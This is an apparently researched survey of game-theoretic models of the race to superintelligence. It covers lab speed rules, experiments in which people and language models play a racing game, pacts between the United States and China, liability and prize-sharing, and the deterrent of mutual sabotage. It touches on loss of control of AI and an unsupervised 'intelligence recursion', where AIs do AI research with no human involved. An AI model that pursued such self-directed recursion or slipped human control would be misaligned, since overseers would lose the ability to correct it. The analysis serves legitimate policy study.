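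Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab bears only its own share of the hazard its speed creates. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set one speed for all three labs, the threshold would be 0.25%.

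In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms top scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs extends this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario. If the chance starts at 25% instead, the rule lowers it to about 4%. If only one of the three labs slows to the common pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

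### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of the race online. In every round, a player who chose the unsafe move advanced 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won 100 points but risked losing everything, with a probability that rose with the leader's unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

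Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe themselves, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last analyses, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the results suggest that warnings about danger may do less to slow a race than evidence that rivals are holding back.

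*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and compared the first five rounds with the human results. People played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the models varied much less from one race to the next than people did.

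It is unclear how far such choices reflect strategy. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played developers, regulators and users. Developers and regulators seemed to behave worse when users made their trust conditional on the regulators' performance, although this was meant to give regulators a reason to do their job.

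### Restraint and its penalties in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Companies can ignore such a call without penalty.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address speed.

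In the commitment model's terms, the accord lets firms make promises but does not punish them for cheating. Auditors could help expose a broken promise, but the accord does not require them to publish their findings, so rivals might never learn of it. Better safety work could also encourage labs to go faster. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed.

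Companies that agree to slow AI development together could face antitrust penalties. The accord's signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns even though the commitments do not cover the speed of development. In the United States, both the government and private parties can bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

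Antitrust law also limits the sanctions in Han's models. One company may usually refuse to work with a reckless rival, but several companies that agree to refuse risk a lawsuit for an illegal boycott. Joint safety standards are easier to defend. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged by their overall effect on competition. Gan also argues for distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

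A law binding every lab could carry penalties and would not require the labs to agree among themselves. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. As Gan points out, doing so would make the audits compulsory but still leave each lab free to choose its own speed.

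## Two great powers that agree not to build superintelligence

A national law can bind every lab in one country, but not the labs in a rival country. If only two states can build a superintelligence, and most models assume these are the United States and China, they could address this by agreeing that neither will build one. If one state defected, only the other could punish it. In the earlier example, nineteen states working at half efficiency had almost ten months before a fast-growing defector outgrew them. A single rival that starts level with the defector falls behind at once unless it starts building too. Most models of this order therefore depend less on punishment than on the danger of the technology, which may deter a state from building even when nobody could stop it.

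### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this danger affects teams that cannot agree to stop. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

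The table applies their formulas with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team has less reason to be careful. When teams don't know their own strength, a team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

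Information about capabilities adds to the danger because teams can see when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses the highest safety level that would keep it ahead even if the runner-up abandoned safety altogether. If its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

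Both effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can help, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to win. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. With *μ* at 1 and the same enmity, two teams are safer if all capabilities are public (a 42% chance of disaster) than if each team knows only its own (56%). Lower enmity always helps. In the table's case of two teams with public capabilities, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

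These results are about knowing how strong a rival is, but two states that have agreed to stop each need to know whether the other has stopped. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do not have the option of stopping.

### When restraint becomes an equilibrium

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The same choice arises after AGI, in a race to superintelligence. The first country to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

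Each country then prefers to accelerate when the other is careful if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain from the better chance of coming first. It equals 2 when *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The table shows what one country receives when *c* is below 2 and when it is above 2.

| Shared cost *c* | Both careful | Accelerates alone | Careful alone | Both accelerate |
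|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In this model, acceleration by either country or both lowers each country's payoff by a fixed amount, so being careful alone doesn't reduce the danger. If that amount is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If it is 3, neither gains by accelerating while the other is careful, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by being careful.

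Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one succeeds. Until then, both earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country must commit permanently to one pace, care is stable if its interim return per round is high enough above the return from accelerating alone. With *c* at 1 and a 10% chance of success per round, the difference must be at least about 0.11. With a 50% chance, it must be at least 1, because the countries have less time to collect interim returns.

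If countries can react to each other, care is easier to sustain with a grim trigger, where each country accelerates for good once the other does. Suppose interim returns are the same at either pace. A country that accelerates first gains an advantage for one round, and then both face the shared risk until one succeeds. With a 10% chance of success per round, care is stable once *c* exceeds 0.2, compared with 2 in the single-round game. If the rival takes seven rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 1.04. Even that threshold may be too low, because in this model a lead built in one round gives no advantage in the next.

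*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result from a worse starting point. In the single-round version of its model, the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the outcome worse, but adding existential risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

### Four strategic worlds

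In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Edward Roussel and colleagues model a race between two states in which the danger depends on how careful the winner is. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which leaves a 15% risk of losing control, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both receive −*C*. When *W* is 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, so any *C* above 0 makes losing control worse than being dominated.

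Racing improves a state's chance of winning. How much it does so depends on *σ*, which measures uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. For two equally capable states, racing against a pausing rival multiplies the odds of winning by e^*k*, where *k* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* and *s* is the safety of racing, here 0.85. With *W* at 1, a state does best to pause against a pausing rival if

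*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*k*))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *s*(e^*k* − 1)/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

| Uncertainty *σ* | Racer's chance against a pausing rival | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | *C* = 0.76 | *C* = 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 82% | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |

Uncertainty makes restraint easier because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage. The next table shows one state's expected payoffs when *σ* is 0.2.

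| Cost of losing control *C* | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Each row belongs to a different strategic world. In the first, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, racing is best whatever the rival does. In the second, Trust, each state wants to do what the other does, and both would prefer to pause. At a *C* of 1.5, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its rival will, but at a *C* of 1 it would need to be about 70% sure. In the third, Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any assurance.

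The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose *σ* is still 0.2 and the leader would win 73% of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader then does best to pause, even against a racing rival, once *C* exceeds about 0.7. But the laggard races against a pausing leader until *C* exceeds about 1.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. For a pact between unequal powers to hold, the weaker one must therefore fear losing control much more than either of two equal powers would need to.

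A smaller prize has the opposite effect. If two states are equal and *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a stable pause falls from 0.76 to 0.23, and the threshold for pausing whatever the rival does falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

In this model, states that pause can still win, and with *W* at 1, even a mutual pause ends with one state safely dominating the other. The pause therefore resembles a moratorium that lasts until the technology is safe more than a permanent ban. Under a permanent ban, both states would keep whatever they already had, so their willingness to comply would also depend on how content they were with it.

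### A catastrophe that does not deter

David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model, the first state to deploy its AI is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is, the states divide a prize *V*, of which the follower's share is *S*. If it is not, both lose *D*. The leader also pays *I* to deploy. Their expected payoffs are

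leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.85, *I* is 1, *D* is 100, the prize is 10 and the winner takes all of it. The leader's expected payoff is −7.5 and the follower's is −15. A state therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if it lets its rival deploy instead. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 1.2 to 18.8. If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays the same and the upper limit rises to about 178, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

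Fear of an unsafe AI can even speed up deployment if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 85% and its rival's at 75%. If the damage from an unsafe AI, *D*, is 100, deploying first reduces the state's expected loss by 10. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless.

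Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues study countries that can still choose whether to race, whereas in this model the race has begun and each state assumes that its rival will accelerate. In the example, changing this assumption can change which choice is better. Suppose that the rival might not deploy if the first state waits, and that both receive 0 if nobody deploys. Waiting is then worth −15 multiplied by the probability that the rival deploys, which is better than the −7.5 from leading if that probability is below 50%. With *D* at 1,000, leading is worth −142.5 and following −150, so waiting is better unless the state is more than 95% sure that its rival will deploy. If the rival might not deploy, the size of the catastrophe affects the choice again, and a larger one makes waiting more attractive.

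The models also differ on what restraint achieves against a racing rival. In Tan's model, the follower faces the same danger as the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has a 32% chance of winning when *σ* is 0.2, and it would win safely. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe for both states from 15% to about 10%, so the cost of catastrophe doesn't cancel out when a state compares pausing with racing. The 32% figure is optimistic for a state that has stopped work altogether, since its chance of winning would be close to zero.

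An agreement could therefore move from one model to the other without any change in the technology. While each state believes the other is complying, the danger helps keep both in the agreement. If one comes to believe, even because of a false report, that the other has a secret project too advanced to stop, it faces something close to Tan's choice.

The models differ on warning shots, meaning serious accidents that fall short of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident that raises *C* can move both states from Preemption to Trust. Tan expects an accident to have little effect unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, and to speed up the race if each state thinks its own AI is the safer one. Both could be right at different times, so an accident would probably do more good before a race than near its end.

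### Liability and a shared prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is private liability, under which a developer must put capital in an escrow account or catastrophe bond before it deploys an AI, and loses that capital if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader faces this penalty, so it does not cancel out.

To make the leader wait as long as the two states would jointly want, the liability has to be 2*D*, because each state loses *D* in a catastrophe. In the example where *D* is 100, a liability of 200 would raise the minimum prize for which the leader would deploy from 1.2 to 36.5. A liability of 20 would raise it to only 4.7.

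In Tan's formula, a developer pays the liability only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, although Tan proposes taking the capital from anyone who deploys without a certificate. If an uncertified developer were sure to lose the capital, 30 would be enough in this example, since that is 15% of 200. But no state could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe. Tan therefore considers liability most useful against accidents that civilisation would survive, and accepts that a state might willingly give up its capital for total dominance. A state that won might also take the money back. Liability looks better suited to companies under a government than to two governments with no authority above them.

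Prize-sharing makes losing less frightening. Tan borrows the idea from the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal for AI developers to share extraordinary profits. The follower's share has to be at least

*S** = (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

This is about 12% when *D* is 1, 38% when *D* is 10, and 48% when *D* is 100. At an equal split, a state gains nothing by going first, so no prize is large enough to make it rush.

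Sharing works in the other models too. If the second country in Abraham and colleagues' example received 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating would fall from 2 to 0.5. A shared loss of 1 would then be enough to make mutual care stable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, sharing lowers *W*.

The winner could break its promise once it became too strong to punish. A share of the profits would also leave the loser dependent on the winner for its safety. The arrangement would be credible only if it gave the other state some control over the system before anyone switched it on.

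### Whether the game is one of trust

Supporters of racing usually describe the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They reject it because they think it overstates the gains from racing and understates the dangers. They argue that winning might not bring complete domination, and that a race would increase the risks of preventive war, of losing control of AI and of misuse by whoever controls it. These risks rest on different enough assumptions that doubting one is little reason to doubt the others.

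*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. A race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. To provide that advantage, the system would have to overtake every other AI and army very quickly, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it would also gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so a democracy that won the race could still become a dictatorship.

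They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 if both cooperate, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for cooperating alone. A state with these payoffs should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to cooperate. The threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set very high, and supporters of racing would dispute that payoff.

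The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion with a simple test. If neither side builds, both keep what they have, which counts as 0. Let *w* be the value of winning and *d* the badness of losing control. Racing alone is worse than a mutual pause if the chance of losing control exceeds

*w*/(*w* + *d*).

A 10% risk of losing control is enough to deter if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the risk is well above 50%. By this test, that claim is true only if winning is at least as good as losing control is bad.

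Some readers thought winning might be very valuable. A winner could use the resources of the universe for its own values, and a superintelligence might let an ageing leader live indefinitely. If winning is as good as losing control is bad (*w* = *d*), the threshold is 50%. If winning is three times as good as losing control is bad, the threshold is 75%.

The post also notes, correctly, that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival. But the fear of losing does affect how much a state must trust its rival before it should pause. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20%, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing the race is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Two states in a trust game could therefore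 still race because each is so afraid of losing to the other.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement has to bring the chance that China builds one below 10%, which requires assurance about China's behaviour as well as a shared dislike of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and stress that each state can influence what the other does.

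Supporters of racing also reply that researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control them. If so, two states that stopped would gain little safety while they waited, and a permanent ban would be easier to justify than a pause meant to make superintelligence safe.

Whether the United States and China could agree to restrain AI development was still disputed in late 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued that restraint is the rational choice for each state. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argued that the two can make the race safer but cannot slow it, and that making it safer serves US security even if the United States does not trust China. In September, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China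 cooperation* (2026) said each government saw the other as the problem. By November they had held their first official dialogue on AI and turned it into a formal bilateral mechanism, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*. Such talks could be decisive in a trust game, where each side mainly needs reassurance, but would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would still gain by breaking its word.

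### Fear in place of punishment

With only two great powers, a would-be defector mainly has to fear its own project, rather than what the other members will do to it, as in larger orders. Unlike with sanctions, nobody has to bear the burden of imposing this deterrent, and it applies equally to a project that nobody discovers. Monitoring is still useful, but mostly to reassure each state that the other is holding back.

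The danger deters only a state that believes in it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards the same way. Suppose instead that one state puts *C* at 0.5 and the other at 1.5 in Roussel and colleagues' model, with *σ* at 0.2. The first races regardless, and the second then does best to race as well. If the second puts *C* at 2.5, it pauses anyway, which gives the less worried state a 68% chance of winning. Each state therefore has to convince its rival that the danger is real, but the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down.

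Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether either government would put *C* above 0.76 or any other threshold. Critics of a moratorium point to different evidence, such as the plan to pursue superintelligence that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

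The people who decide may also have different incentives than their country does. An essay in TIME made this point about researchers and investors, who may care far more than the public about which company wins. A president facing an election in two years might accept a risk that the country as a whole would not. Katzke and Futerman's warning about power at home also applies, because the officials who would control a superintelligence might see that power as a benefit.

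Fear may also fade as the technology improves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, safer racing is also slower, so progress in safety raises the threshold for a stable pause only moderately. The threshold would rise much more if researchers made racing safer without slowing it down. With *σ* at 0.2, a racing state would keep its 68% chance of beating an equal that pauses. If the risk of losing control fell from 15% to 5%, the threshold would rise from 0.76 to about 4.3. At a risk of 1%, it would rise to about 25.

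## Rival states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects

Even if safety research makes states less afraid of their own AI, they could still have reason to fear their rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect other states to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

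MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. A state whose rival is close to superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival can control it, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect that state to sabotage the project before it is finished. Sabotage would be feasible because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. They recommend that states keep one another's projects vulnerable and agree on rules that make sabotage less likely to start a war.

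The possible responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the offending state a chance to back down. States would tell one another in advance what would provoke an attack, the main example being an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. States would also build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and accept inspections that can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) presents all this as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can set up something more stable.

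### Why a promise not to dominate fails

War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be a peaceful bargain that both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that such a bargain can still fail if one side is about to become much stronger and cannot commit to honouring it afterwards. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the benefits of avoiding war cannot compensate the declining side.

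For example, suppose two states share something worth 100 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it permanently, but each side loses the equivalent of 10 a year because of the war. With even odds, each expects 50 − 10, or 40 a year, from fighting, which is worth 400 in total at a yearly discount factor of 0.9.

Now suppose one of the two states will have a superintelligence next year, which will cut the other's chance of winning a war from 50% to 5%. The weaker state would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so the stronger one will be able to take everything without a war. Even if the stronger state hands over the full 100 this year, peace is worth only 100 to the weaker state, against 400 for attacking now. The stronger state would be willing to promise it 50 a year forever, which would leave both better off than a war, but nothing will make the stronger state keep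 that promise once it has the superintelligence.

A slower shift makes peace possible. If the same fall from 50% to 5% takes seven years in equal steps, the rising state can keep its rival content by giving it 98 in the first year and less each year, down to 14 in the seventh. If the fall takes six years, even the full 100 isn't enough in the first year. This supports part of the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute dominance. The leader would still have to make large concessions while it was ahead, and neither government has shown much sign of wanting to.

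Nuclear weapons might also limit the shift. If the weaker state gets its usual 50 this year, it has no reason to attack as long as its weapons can secure it at least 39 a year afterwards. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. They cite his contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They reply that a state might be quick to shoot in a crisis even if its fears of losing its deterrent were unjustified.

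The leading state could try to make its promise binding. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. China would have to be able to verify that the United States had done this, and the United States may not want to limit itself in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war most plausible when no such commitment is available.

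In the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the states that are behind attack the one in front. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war over AGI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense, because a state with a monopoly has seen what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent one must act on a forecast. If one of the twenty states broke the agreement and got ahead, it might attack first to stop the other nineteen from catching up.

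The newsletter Import AI concluded from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. MAIM can work only if governments hold this belief, because otherwise they would have no reason to threaten each other. But the belief also makes them more willing to attack on weak evidence.

### Projects that are hard to see

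Fearon takes the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro let a state choose whether to build up its strength. If its rival can see a build-up and would attack to stop it, the state has no reason to start, so there is neither a build-up nor a war, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to produce. If the rival cannot see clearly, the state may try to build up in secret, and the rival may attack even when the state has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

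If a state can see nothing of its rival's research, most of its attacks can hit a rival that is complying. Suppose sabotage always works but provokes retaliation that does the state 10 units of harm, while a successful secret project would do it 200. The state should attack if it puts the chance of a secret project above 5%. If it never attacked, the rival would build, and if it always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by building, so in equilibrium both have to be unpredictable. The rival builds 5% of the time, which means that 95% of attacks hit a state that was complying. If a successful project would do 1,000 units of harm, the rival builds only 1% of the time, but 99% of attacks are mistakes.

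Real states could observe some of each other's AI work, though perhaps not the parts that matter most. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), says that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres. That monitoring could miss advances like that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms. A state that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service could also appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. Each side would know that the other might misread it this way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

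It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. David Abecassis sees the same problem with the intelligence recursion in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, and a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, whatever its developers intended.

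Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. But the United States could still retaliate after its grid went down, so it can leave the threshold vague and decide later. States facing a rival's superintelligence project would have to decide whether to sabotage it before they knew how it would turn out.

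They also reply that early, mild sabotage would show a rival what won't be tolerated, and that the threat of worse would push it to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular if the threat is against something that states can't observe until the inspectors arrive. States would then have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI, and the rival would probably regard that as blackmail.

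Researchers also disagree about how much warning states would get. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, states would have to set the line much earlier. Abecassis suggests setting it at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would deter advanced AI development in general, so states would give up some of its benefits.

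### Sabotage that only delays

Even a state that finds a project in time may be unable to stop it. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model, and computers spread across many sites are hard to disable all at once. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development on both sides but never stopped it.

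Whether slowing a project is enough depends on how quickly it recovers. If attacks every six months each destroy three months of work, the project advances at half speed. If they each destroy five months of work, it advances at a sixth of its normal speed. If they each destroy all six, a project that needs more than six months of work can never finish. Sabotage could therefore look useless for a long time and then stop a project after a modest improvement. A modest improvement in the project's defenses could also get it moving again, and a project that has survived several attacks will probably have learned to protect itself.

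Abecassis's sharper objection is about incentives. In an earlier commentary, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well try. By the earlier detection formula, when a state loses so little by failing, the others can deter it only by stopping nearly every attempt. To deter it with less certain sabotage, they would have to add a lasting punishment, which means escalating towards targets that have nothing to do with AI.

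Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state must spend money to protect its project, and if it keeps going after several warnings, the others learn how hostile it is. They also expect the threat to steer it away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. These benefits are real, but they are limited to slowing a defector down and identifying it. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders may also be more cautious than an expected-value calculation implies, and might be unwilling to bet a huge investment on a project that others will probably wreck.

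Assuming that the United States is ahead, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three would happen is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and an order would need a much longer delay than six months to last for decades.

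### The risk of nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would dare to carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres.

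The risk that a rival should accept can be written down. Let *d* be the chance that the project would lead to domination if left alone, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *e* the chance that sabotage would lead to nuclear war. If *D* is the loss from domination and *W* the loss from nuclear war, sabotage is worthwhile when

*d* × *s* × *D* > *e* × *W*.

The table uses invented probabilities and treats nuclear war as twice as bad as domination.

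| Stage of the project | Chance it leads to domination | Chance sabotage stops it | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Late | 80% | 15% | 6% |

An AI project is easy to sabotage early on, but it may fail anyway. Later the danger is obvious, but the project is larger and better protected. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible between these two stages, and a defector would try to get through that period unnoticed.

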